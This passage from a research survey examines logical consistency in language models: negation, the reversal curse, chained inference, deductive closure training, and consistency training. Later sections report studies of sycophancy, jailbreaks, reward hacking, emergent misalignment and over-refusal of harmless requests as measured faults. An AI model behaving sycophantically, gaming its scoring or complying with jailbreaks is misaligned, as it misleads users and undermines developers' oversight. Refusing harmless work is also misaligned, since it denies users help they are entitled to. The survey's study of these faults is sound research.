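To test whether the model understood "not" itself, Kassner and colleagues added attributes that had no opposites. They took facts the model had seen and inserted or removed the word "not". For 38% of these facts, the model tended to predict the same attribute with and without "not", as if Jupiter were both striped and not striped. It had learned which words were opposites but had no general concept of negation. They also cite a study from the same year by Goodwin and colleagues, which found that language models could score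 well overall on inference between sentences without making those inferences systematically.

The networks in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, which failed with "exclusive or" as described earlier, show which combinations cause the trouble. Each network received a logical formula and had to find true-or-false values that made it true. For "not a, and either b or c", one correct answer is that a is false and b is true. A Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, gave a correct answer for 94% of new formulas.

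The experiment then removed one combination at a time from the training data, often replacing it with an equivalent form. For example, "not (a or b)" became "not a and not b", so the networks still saw formulas with that meaning. The Transformers handled most of the missing combinations. They could negate a variable that they had never seen negated, and could place an "exclusive or" inside an "and" without having seen one there. But, as with "exclusive or", they could not apply "not" to an "and" or an "or" without having seen it negated in training, even in the shortest formulas.

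Transformers often gave the same answer with "not" as without it. Given "not (a or b)", one answered that a was true and b was false, although the formula requires both to be false. Other designs did somewhat better, and a recurrent network, which reads the symbols one after another, solved short examples of a negated "exclusive or". But no design solved "not (a or b)" when its training data left out that combination.

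These networks had fewer than two million weights, so the result may not carry over to large language models. But it suggests a weakness that testing negation only on simple claims would miss. A model might satisfy negation for "It will rain" and for "The train will be late", yet assign probability 0.3 to "It will rain and the train will be late" and 0.6 to its negation, which sum to 0.9 instead of 1. Held-out checks for negation should include compound claims as well as simple ones.

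### Failing to reverse a fact

Models that predict text from left to right often fail to reverse facts that they should be able to reverse, which is the opposite of over-applying symmetry. Berglund and colleagues named this the "reversal curse" in 2023. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) reproduced it with Llama-2-7B in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. After training on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model correctly answered 95.3% of questions asked in the same direction, but correctly named the child of a given parent only 2.2% of the time.

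*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the common description of the reversal curse as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A" is misleading, because swapping the two names does not always give a valid inference. For example, "a poodle is a dog" does not imply that a dog is a poodle. A model that learned to swap names everywhere would overcome the reversal curse but over-apply symmetry.

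Zhu and colleagues tested whether the models fail because they don't understand inverse relations or because the names come in an unfamiliar order. Suppose a model has read "A is the father of B". Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires knowing how "son" relates to "father", but goes from A to B, as the training sentence did. Answering "Who is the father of B?" requires no inference, but goes from B to A. The models answered more than 95% of the "son" questions correctly under the best conditions, but at most about 50% of the "father" questions, so the order was the main obstacle. For people's jobs, where the training data included sentences in both orders, the order of the question made almost no difference.

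One remedy is to hide words during training and have the model restore them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this on facts about fictional celebrities. The training data gave about half the facts in both directions and the test facts in one direction only. Ordinary left-to-right training produced almost no correct reversals. Trained with hidden words, a version of BERT reversed 86.4% of the test facts and Gemma 3, a left-to-right model with four billion weights, reversed 45.0%. But when the training never hid the name the test would ask for, both scores fell to zero.

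The remedy therefore worked only when the model was trained to recover the first name from the rest of the sentence, which is what the reversed question requires. This may also explain why BERT reversed facts so readily in the experiment by Kassner and colleagues, since BERT is normally trained to restore hidden words.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity for a fact and for its reverse, and found that the two patterns were far apart. A simple classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from certain other pairs of facts, such as unrelated facts in Gemma's case. They infer that the models store the two directions as separate entries, although their test could have missed a more complicated link. If so, a developer who corrects one entry may leave the other unchanged, which would make a previously consistent model inconsistent.

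In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences with no new information to the training data, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", but no reversed facts. This raised the success rate of a model with one billion weights on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

They explain the effect with a proof about a very simple model. The model scores each possible answer by adding a contribution from the name in the question and one from the relation. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" links Alice to Bob but not Bob to Alice in particular, so all the wives in the data get the same score when the question is about Bob's wife. The extra sentences link every name to itself. Training tends to settle on weights that are simple in a specific mathematical sense, and the simplest weights that fit all the sentences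 also link Bob to Alice.

This is closer to real transfer than training on the reversed direction. But the proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", and it covers only relations that pair each person with one other. It therefore explains how a model might use an inverse relation it already represents, but not how it would learn one.

All these tests also require the model to produce a name. They do not show whether a model that cannot name Karen Lawrence's child would reject the complete sentence "Karen Lawrence's child is Jennifer Lawrence" if asked about it. The model's stated probabilities would be inconsistent only if it rejected that sentence while accepting the original one.

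### How much certainty a chain can lose

Small errors can add up along a chain of inferences, as they can in deriving the contrapositive. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to "The pump has failed" and 0.98 to the rule "If the pump has failed, the cooling has stopped". The lower limit used for transitivity applies here too, so a coherent model must give at least 0.95 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.93 to "The cooling has stopped". If the model violates this condition by up to 0.01, it may give only 0.92, which is 0.03 less than it gave to "The pump has failed".

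If each further step uses one rule that is false with probability at most ε and adds a violation of at most δ, then after n steps

p(last claim) ≥ p(first claim) − n(ε + δ).

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed minimum is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 after five steps and only 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 after twenty. From the 32nd step on, there is no guarantee. Dragonevskiy proves a slightly more general version and credits the classical result, which has no δ, to Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams.

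These figures are for the worst case, in which no two errors occur together. If each step instead failed independently with probability 0.03, the last claim would have a probability of about 0.82 after five steps and 0.52 after twenty.

Consistency training can reduce δ, the violation at each step, but it cannot make uncertain rules certain. Removing δ completely would raise the guarantee after twenty steps from 0.35 to 0.55. A developer could easily dismiss a violation of 0.01 per step as noise, but over twenty steps it adds up to 0.20.

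The bound also sets only a minimum for confidence in the conclusion. Dragonevskiy argues that a model which overstates its confidence at the end of a chain gives a betting opponent a sure profit, but this is true only if some other constraint sets a maximum. A chain of implications does not, since the cooling might have stopped for another reason. A model could coherently give 0.95 to the pump failure and 0.99 to the last claim in the chain, even if it had no good grounds for the 0.99.

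### Longer problems and unaided second steps

The bound applies to a model that makes small errors at each step. In experiments, real models can lose much more accuracy than the bound implies when a problem is longer than those in training.

The Transformers in the study of logical formulas trained on formulas with at most 35 symbols. On longer formulas, their accuracy fell from 94% to 66%. The accuracy of a version given each symbol's place in the formula's structure fell less, from 91% to 77%. The longer formulas had about the same share of correct solutions as the shorter ones, so guessing was no harder. The networks probably had trouble applying familiar operations across a longer structure.

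Learning to combine even two facts can be difficult. In the experiment by Kassner and colleagues, the model memorized nearly all its training facts but got only 0.01% of the unseen two-step conclusions right. Precision rose as high as 76% when they arranged the invented things in groups of ten, so that every plane was faster than every car and every car faster than every bike.

The model may have improved without combining facts. Ten planes and ten bikes give 100 conclusions of the form "this plane is faster than this bike", and the training data contained about 90 of them. The model could have filled in the rest based on the planes' similarity to one another, without using the facts about cars.

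Zhu and colleagues also found a sudden improvement in their models' ability to infer that A is the grandfather of C from the facts that A is the father of B and B is the father of C. Accuracy was near zero after training on 50,000 groups of people and 47.6% after 100,000. But models that had only learned to choose between the two other names in the prompt would also be right about half the time, so this result is weak evidence that the models had learned to combine the facts.

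Larger models trained on ordinary text also struggle to combine facts when they have to answer immediately. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives three people's birth years, followed by three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The model has to follow a link to the right person and then find that person's birth year. Guessing is correct 33.3% of the time. Transformers with eight billion weights reached about 50% after training on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. The other designs did not reliably beat guessing.

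*ImplicitHop* (2026) separates the difficulty of combining facts from the difficulty of recalling them. It reports tests of three large models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with written reasoning switched off. In one condition the prompt contained the necessary facts, hidden among others, and in another the models had to recall them.

| Steps in the chain | Facts in the prompt | Facts recalled from memory |
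|---|---|---|
| Two | At least 94% | 37–64% |
| Three | At least 94% | Not given here |
| Four or more | 29% or less at six steps | 12% or less |

The models could recall every fact in these chains, so forgetting cannot explain the low scores. If a model recalled each of two facts correctly 99% of the time, it would recall both at least 98% of the time. The loss at the second step is therefore much larger than such small errors would produce.

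Researchers disagree about why models fail at questions that require combining two facts, such as who is married to the prime minister of a certain country. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier work which found that a model often retrieves the linking fact, here the prime minister's name, but doesn't use it in its later layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that models don't work through the steps in order. Instead, the accumulated context can make information about the final answer available early, and this information can influence the answer. If so, even a correct answer need not come from a chain of inferences.

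Both accounts matter for consistency training. Penalizing inconsistency on single steps can make a model's answers to separate questions consistent with each other, but it doesn't train the model to use one recalled fact to find another. The improvement on transitivity after negation training, discussed earlier, doesn't show whether the model can do this, because those tests compared the probabilities of three claims that the model saw in full.

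### Adding consequences to the training data

If a model combines facts well in a prompt but badly from memory, a developer can have it work out the consequences of those facts in a prompt and then train it on the results. Akyürek and colleagues call this deductive closure training. The deductive closure of a set of claims is everything that follows from them.

The method starts with claims from a trusted source or from the model. The model writes further claims that follow from each one or contradict it, and estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The method then looks for the most probable set of true-or-false labels that respects these logical links, and trains the model on the claims labelled true.

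For example, suppose the model gives "Whales are fish" a 0.6 probability of being true. It then writes an implication, "Whales have gills", and a contradiction, "Whales are mammals", and gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. If whales are fish, they must have gills and cannot be mammals, so the only consistent labels score 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006. If whales are not fish, the highest-scoring labels are that they have no gills and are mammals, which score 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. The method therefore rejects the original claim, although the model gave it a probability above 0.5, and trains on "Whales are mammals".

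Akyürek and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, using claims the model had written. The model's accuracy at judging factual claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5%. It rose to only 77.5% when they skipped the step that finds consistent labels, so that step probably contributed to the gain.

They also tested 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The table shows how often the model judged both claims true, judged both false, or got both right. The figures for "both false" follow from the published accuracy, because a model that gives both claims the same label gets exactly one right.

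| Training | Both judged true | Both judged false | Both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| The model's original claims only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% |
| With contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% |
| With implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% |

Contradictory answers became less common, but the model also called both claims false more often. These answers are mistaken but not contradictory, since Zendaya could in principle have grown up in neither country. Part of the improvement in coherence may therefore come from the model answering "false" more often. Training on the original claims alone also produced nearly all of the drop in contradictions that the full method did, so the generated implications explain little of it.

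The benefit was clearer when Akyürek and colleagues taught the model new facts. A model that learns who has become prime minister should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. After ordinary training on ten new facts, the model answered 0.7% of such questions correctly. It reached 41.7% when it recalled related facts, combined them with the new ones and trained on the conclusions. The method helped less with 1,000 new facts, where it raised accuracy from 4.1% to 12.3%.

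It also helped with reversal. The model named the child of a given parent in 48.3% of cases, up from 2.2%. For facts that link a person to a description, the reversed scores reached only 10.7% and 15.7%, depending on the direction of the training sentences. Akyürek and colleagues used a general prompt for generating implications. They say a prompt designed for this test could produce all the reversed sentences.

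The method avoids the problem of transfer more than it solves it, because the model becomes consistent on a consequence by training on that consequence. Akyürek and colleagues generated only direct implications of the original claims. If every claim had ten implications, the fifth layer alone would contain 100,000 claims for each original one, and any mistake in an early layer could spread to later ones.

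### Given premises and a model's own answers

Drawing conclusions from given premises is a different skill from keeping one's own answers consistent. Given "All whales are fish" and "All fish have gills", a good reasoner concludes that all whales have gills, whether or not the premises are true. But a model that gives both premises a high probability and the conclusion a low one can become coherent either by raising the probability of the conclusion or by lowering the probability of a premise. Here it should lower the probability that whales are fish. Deduction exercises reward only raising the probability of the conclusion, because they treat the premises as fixed.

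A model also has to find the relevant claims before it can compare them. Kassner and colleagues make this point about a 2020 study by Clark and colleagues, which gave BERT all the necessary facts when testing its reasoning. People can infer that Y borders X if they learned long ago that X borders Y, even when nobody reminds them.

Even when the prompt contains all the information they need, models are better at checking whether a set of true-or-false labels is consistent than at finding every consistent set. *LogiConBench* gives models two to five statements. In one task, the statements are already labeled, and the model has to decide whether the labels conflict. The best models of 2025 were right about 85% to 95% of the time. In another task, the model has to list every set of labels that avoids a conflict. GPT-5 did best on this task, but its list was completely correct only 34% of the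 time.

Averages on the easier task can also hide a model's tendency to give the same answer almost every time. With five statements and no worked examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized 95.1% of the consistent sets but only 2.4% of the inconsistent ones, so it must have answered "no conflict" in nearly every case. It would have scored very well on a test of only consistent sets, just as the model that reversed every fact scored very well on symmetric relations.

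The experiments by Zhu and colleagues show most directly that a model can be good at applying rules to facts in the prompt and bad at applying them to facts it read in training, or the reverse. They tested the same models on both. As the number of groups in the training data grew, accuracy with facts in the prompt rose from near zero to above 95%. Accuracy on the consequences of remembered facts fell from above 95% with 2,000 groups to below 5% with 200,000. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to limited capacity, since the models had many more names to memorize, and larger models did better. The models with the most training data would have scored best on a test that supplied the premises, even though they could hardly apply the same rules to what they had read.

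## Agreement under pressure and between words and behaviour

A model can also contradict itself because of something in the prompt that is irrelevant to the answer. For example, it may answer a history question correctly, then switch to a wrong answer when the user favours it. Researchers call this sycophancy, and can train against it by rewarding the model for giving the same answer with and without the user's opinion. A related kind of training rewards a model for behaving as it says it would.

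These experiments help test whether models can acquire a disposition toward coherence, because the causes of inconsistency differ so much. If a model trained to ignore a user's opinion also became steadier under other kinds of pressure, it would have learned more than the trained pattern. The experiments are weaker evidence about logic, because they nearly always require only that two answers match, and a model can often achieve this by ignoring part of the prompt. It never has to work out what the probability of one claim implies for another.

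### From one misleading hint to others

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer multiple-choice questions and write out its reasoning. They then added a hint to each question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and trained the model to reproduce its original reasoning and answer. They picked the hinted option at random, so the hint was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

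The only hint used in training was a user suggesting an answer. The tests added eight other influences and used questions from different datasets. For most influences, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it towards that answer. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it shows how often the answer changed. The control model was trained for as long on its own answers to questions without hints.

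| Influence | Before training | Control | Trained to ignore suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Worked example in the prompt has a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Symbol that marked correct answers now marks a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact draws attention to one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Lucky or unlucky outcome of a bet | 34 | 33 | 25 |
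| Wrong answer placed in the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained influences | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The average for the untrained influences fell by 16 points, and the control accounts for 5. The other 11 are good evidence of transfer, since the comparison isolates the effect of the hints. Variety in training mattered, as it did for the models that learned inverse relations. The training used 64 wordings of the suggestion. With only one wording, the average fell by about a fifth instead of more than a third.

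The two weakest results suggest that the model learned to ignore added text that draws it towards an option. Swapping the order of two options adds no text to the prompt, and Chua and colleagues suspect that the training failed there because the model had nothing to ignore. An argument for a wrong answer does add text, but the model may copy the argument's faulty steps instead of simply being drawn to an option.

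Chua and colleagues also wrote ten rewordings of each question and measured how widely the model's answers varied, using entropy. An even split between two answers scores 1 bit. The untrained model scored 1.01 bits, and both the trained model and the control scored 1.10. Training the model to give the same answer despite a hint therefore did not make its answers more consistent across rewordings, although both kinds of consistency mean giving the same answer to the same question.

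### Flattery, jailbreaks and frustration

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method at Google DeepMind to newer models and to a second problem, jailbreaks, which surround a harmful request with text meant to get past a model's refusal. They selected requests that a model refused when they were asked plainly but answered with the extra text, and trained the model to refuse both versions the way it had refused the plain one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

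This effect is large, but it is weak evidence of transfer because the published result combines kinds of jailbreak that appeared in training with kinds that did not. The benefit may also come more from practice at refusing than from consistency. When Irpan and colleagues trained on responses from an older model instead of the model's own, the results on jailbreaks were sometimes better and sometimes worse.

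Another method trains the model to match its internal activity, rather than its answers, on the two versions of a prompt. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but in Gemma 3 4B, training on answers pushed the internal activity for the two versions further apart. A model can therefore learn to give matching answers without processing the prompts more similarly.

Irpan and colleagues trained models against sycophancy and jailbreaks separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 3 27B to test whether training against one helps with the other. The study also included two more problems. In one, an attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. In the other, the model's replies come to resemble distress as the user repeatedly rejects its answers.

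| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Supplied openings | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 4.50 |
| Against sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 5.91 |
| Against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Against frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Lower is better on every measure. Sycophancy is measured relative to the untrained model, and the jailbreak figure is the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded. The figure for supplied openings is how much they increased compliance, and frustration is another model's rating out of ten.

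Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, but training against sycophancy barely affected jailbreaks. The first result is puzzling because the same training did not reduce jailbreaks on the jailbreak test, so there was no improvement that could have spread to sycophancy. The table also has no control for further training, and in the GPT-3.5 experiment the control alone reduced the influence of users' suggestions by 28%.

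The harmful effect of frustration training is more informative. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is right when a user rejects its answers but wrong when a user presses for something dangerous. The model seems to have carried over this way of responding to pressure. If it had instead learned to answer as it would without pressure, it should have refused more jailbreaks, assuming it refused the same requests when asked plainly.

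The evidence for transfer in either direction is thin. In a LessWrong post, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say that they "cherry-picked" the strongest training runs for these tests and that the transfer is not yet well understood. The sycophancy run matched internal activity while the other two matched answers, so the method may explain some of the differences between rows.

### Ignoring too much

A model trained to ignore part of a prompt may apply this too broadly and refuse harmless requests. After training on its own refusals, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. It answered 88.3% when trained on internal activity instead, but that method stopped far fewer jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would reduce the problem, and some of their milder settings reduced helpfulness less.

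The GPT-3.5 model that had learned to resist suggestions also got worse at tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes, such as copying a misspelled sentence exactly. Its accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

Gautam and colleagues found both useful transfer and over-application in one experiment. A prompt full of biographical facts about a person can lead a model to answer as that person, for example by adopting a dictator's views. They trained a model to keep answering as itself when given such facts about one historical figure. When they trained on the model's answers, it also resisted the other 43 personas in the test and could still discuss harmless figures constructively. When they instead matched its internal activity in one type of layer, it resisted the personas just as well but lost much of its ability to discuss harmless figures constructively.

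### Making descriptions match behaviour

A person doesn't need to know how a model should act to check whether it acts as it says it would. *Self-CTRL*, described earlier, rewards self-descriptions that predict behaviour, and it takes the description and the behaviour from separate conversations.

The simpler of its two experiments used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. A model learned to produce realistic sequences of flips for all of them and to state the probability of heads for half. Its training on the other half included only flips, and it stated those coins' probabilities badly even though it could imitate their flips.

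Consistency training then used 40 of the coins it had seen only through flips. The model stated a probability of heads, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that such a coin would produce the model's own flips. If the model produced eight heads and two tails, stating 0.8 would earn

8 log 0.8 + 2 log 0.2 ≈ −5.0,

while stating 0.5 would earn about −6.9. The reward never used the coin's true probability.

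The other ten coins were kept for testing. R² is 1 when the stated probabilities match the flips exactly and 0 when they are no better than giving the average for every coin. On the ten test coins, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64, close to the 0.65 on the coins used for consistency training. Direct training on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins gave 0.62. The model had evidently learned something about reporting its own behaviour that applied beyond particular coins. It also had to relate a number to a frequency, which is harder than repeating an answer. But ten coins are a small sample, and training and testing used the same task.

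The second experiment, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used ten categories of requests that test a model's rules. The model described how it handles a category, then separately answered a request from it. Several judges, all versions of the same model reasoning from different ethical theories, scored whether the answer followed the stated rule, and their average score was the reward. The researchers expected the judges to disagree more about vague rules, which would lower the reward for those rules.

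Trivial consistency was a problem here too, since a model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. Without safeguards, the rules often became just "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour. The researchers therefore asked for specific conditions in each rule and, when training behaviour, also rewarded the model for engaging with requests that the rule allowed.

Training on eight categories raised the judges' scores on the two left out, hate speech and vulnerable audiences. As an outside test, a Gemini model read the stated rules and wrote new requests that the tested model should refuse if it followed them. The tested model refused 36% of such requests before training and 92% after training that changed only its descriptions. When training changed the behaviour instead, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a separate safety test fell from 15.0% to 0.5%,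 but refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose from about 1% to 10%.

Training for consistency may not have caused the change in behaviour. A comparison model was rewarded by judges who saw its answers but no stated rule, and it did slightly better on the Gemini test than the model trained to follow its own rules. The evidence that *Self-CTRL* improves descriptions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves behaviour. The two experiments were also separate, so they don't show whether learning to describe coins helps a model describe its refusals. The paper presents the method as a targeted tool and does not claim that it would make a model consistent in every domain.

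### When the original answers are bad

Training a model to repeat its answer to a plain question helps only if that answer is good. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model had refused when asked plainly, and warned that the training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested models that already misbehaved.

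The researchers fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion weights to develop one of four faults, producing 108 misbehaving models. They then measured how often each fault appeared before and after applying seven consistency methods. Two of the methods were the ones used at Google DeepMind. In the other five, the model answered new prompts and was then trained on a processed version of its answers. For example, one method kept the most confident of three answers, another kept only answers that agreed across formats, and a third had the model revise its own draft.

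For the two Google DeepMind methods, the table shows the share of runs in which the fault became less common and the average change in its rate, in percentage points.

| Fault | Runs with less of it | Change when matching answers | Change when matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples) | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
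| Spurious correlations (relying on a misleading cue) | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The paper reports 602 runs in total, but its counts for the four faults add up to 682, so the percentages may be slightly off. Such an error would be too small to explain the contrast between sycophancy and the first two faults.

The rise in sycophancy seems to contradict the earlier experiments, which used two of the same methods. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Their models had learned to confirm users' arithmetic from examples in which the users were always right, and went on to confirm wrong answers too. The models' answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic already, so consistency training reinforced the sycophancy. Among Llama models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in versions without prior training as assistants and did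 not rise in versions with that training.

### Why training on a model's own answers changes it

Consistency training could change how often a model misbehaves, because it favours some answers over others. Suppose a model misbehaves in half its answers, and a method samples three answers and keeps the one the model is most confident in. If the model is always more confident when it misbehaves, the kept answer shows misbehaviour unless all three are good, so the rate rises to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If it is always less confident when it misbehaves, the rate falls to 12.5%, and if confidence is unrelated to misbehaviour, the rate stays at 50%. Africa and Mani prove a general version of this result.

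In their data, though, most of the scores used to choose answers had almost no relation to misbehaviour. In a test of reward hacking, generating a single answer, with no selection, worked about as well as choosing among many. They conclude that the main cause is a shift in the data. The processed answers as a whole differ from what the model would normally write, both in style and in the prompts they respond to, and training on them moves the model towards that distribution.

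A control experiment supports this explanation for the falls in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but not for the rise in sycophancy. Africa and Mani trained models on their single most likely answer to each prompt, without scoring, selection or revision. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, although the average fall in emergent misalignment was only 0.8 points. Sycophancy did not rise in the control, but it rose by 4.2 points when the method chose the most confident answer and by 7.8 when the model revised its draft. They attribute the rise to selection and revision. This is hard to reconcile with scores that barely distinguish good answers from bad ones, and they do not give a full causal explanation.

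They also suggest that consistency training weakens unstable faults and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than measuring how much one model's behaviour varies. The pattern may also depend on model size. In a few exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, emergent misalignment disappeared but reward hacking increased.

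The study's most important result for the question of transfer comes from its control, in which training a model on its own answers reduced two faults even though no step compared one answer with another. A reduction in an untrained fault after consistency training is therefore not enough to show that the model has become more coherent.

Untrained behaviour can also get worse. Africa and Mani tested the models on harmful requests unrelated to most of the faults. The average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Further fine-tuning of any kind might weaken refusals, so consistency itself may not be the cause, but a developer who measured only consistency would have missed the change.

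## A general disposition or learned patterns

Consistency training has improved some behaviour it did not target, left some unchanged and made some worse. One explanation is that training gives a model a general tendency to make its answers fit together, called a coherence disposition. A competing explanation is that the model learns only to satisfy the trained relations in familiar forms, which is called pattern-specific learning.

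### What each reading predicts

An exact comparison requires a measure that covers every relation, such as the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's answers on a whole set of claims. The baseline would be the untrained model's answers, repaired for the trained relations only, as ArbitrageForecaster does. If training taught only those relations, the trained model should score about the same as this baseline. If training produced a general disposition to be consistent, the trained model should score better, even on claims and relations absent from training.

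Dragonevskiy suggests that the effect depends on vocabulary, an explanation that falls between a general disposition and learned patterns. On this view, training makes the model's answers about the trained words more coherent across all relations, but does not improve its answers about other words.

The table shows what each reading predicts after training on negation and symmetry.

| Test | Coherence disposition | Pattern-specific learning | Intermediate reading |
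|---|---|---|---|
| Trained relation, new vocabulary | Fewer violations | Fewer violations if the form is familiar | No change |
| Independent relation, trained vocabulary | Fewer violations | No change | Fewer violations |
| Independent relation, new vocabulary | Fewer violations | No change | No change |
| "Is the parent of", which is not symmetric | The model does not reverse it, because both directions cannot be true | The model may reverse it if the sentence looks like the trained ones | No change |
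| An opponent that searches for new violations | Finds few anywhere | Finds about as many as before outside the trained relations | Finds them mainly among untrained words |

Each reading has some evidence against it. Training on microeconomics made a model's answers about medicine and maths agree better across languages, which the intermediate reading does not predict. Transitivity improved for vocabulary covered by the negation training, which pattern-specific learning does not predict, though the truth anchor may have caused that improvement. Calanzone and colleagues trained a model on negation and found no general improvement on implications about new subjects, contrary to what a disposition predicts. All three results would fit a model that learned the trained relation in a fairly general form and also became more coherent about the trained words.

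The last two rows have been tested less. Small models have reversed asymmetric relations, but they learned to do so from ordinary training on invented facts. Dragonevskiy's learned opponent could search only the two trained relations. Even a perfect disposition toward coherence would not stop a model from inferring "B admires A" from "A admires B", since the two statements are consistent.

### Two models with the same scores

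Two models can pass all the trained checks for different reasons. Suppose a parcel will arrive on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and both models have been trained on negation. Model S stores one set of probabilities for the three days, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and calculates every answer from it. Model P stores a separate answer to each question, and training has adjusted these answers pair by pair until the probabilities of each claim and its negation sum to 1.

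| Claim | Model S | Model P |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives on Monday | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It does not arrive on Monday | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It arrives on Tuesday or Wednesday | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| It arrives on neither Tuesday nor Wednesday | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Both models satisfy negation perfectly. But Model P gives different probabilities to "not on Monday" and "on Tuesday or Wednesday", which describe the same event. Li and colleagues include this comparison in a set of ten questions about three options. For each option, they ask whether it is correct, whether it is not correct, and whether one of the other two is correct. In the tenth question, they ask the model to choose among all three.

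Failing this test would show that a model works like Model P, but passing it would not prove that a model works like Model S, because a developer could add the new pairs to the training data and Model P would learn those too. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives exact conditions for a model's answers about a pair of claims to fit a single distribution, but warns that these conditions also test only one pair at a time.

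A more decisive test changes one belief and checks which other answers change. Suppose a developer briefly trains both models on the statement that the parcel will not arrive on Monday, then asks the other questions in fresh conversations. Model S's stored probabilities for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday become 0, 0.6 and 0.4, so its answer for "Tuesday or Wednesday" rises to 1. In Model P, only the answers about Monday change, and "Tuesday or Wednesday" stays at 0.65. The developer has to use training because a model that sees the statement in the prompt could work out the consequences while answering.

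When Akyürek and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B new facts by ordinary training, it behaved much like Model P, getting almost every question about the facts' consequences wrong. But it had not been trained for consistency. Running the same test before and after consistency training would show whether that training moved a model closer to Model S.

### The argument from a single internal estimate

The case for a disposition rests on the idea that models already resemble Model S on the inside, and that their answers don't yet reflect it. It needs four premises:

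- **One estimate.** For each claim, the model holds one internal estimate of whether it is true, however someone words the question.
- **Fit.** The estimates for different claims fit together.
- **Departure.** Violations arise mainly because the stated probabilities depart from these estimates.
- **Repair.** Consistency training makes the stated probabilities follow the estimates, instead of adjusting them pair by pair.

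If all four hold, training on negation should also repair implication, conjunction and other relations. The premise about fit is needed because a single estimate per claim guarantees agreement only between different ways of asking about that claim. If a model's internal estimates were 0.9 for Rex being a poodle and 0.3 for Rex being a dog, making its answers follow them would preserve the implication violation.

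One argument for the premise about repair is that, as training adds more constraints, one shared estimate may become easier to learn than thousands of separate adjustments. Pres and colleagues make a similar point about training a model's self-descriptions to match its behaviour. A compact representation of what the model tends to do would be simpler than a separate link between each description and each behaviour, although consistency does not strictly require such a representation. A narrow set of checks, such as negation alone, may therefore be too easy to satisfy by adjusting each pair separately.

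### Truth directions and negation

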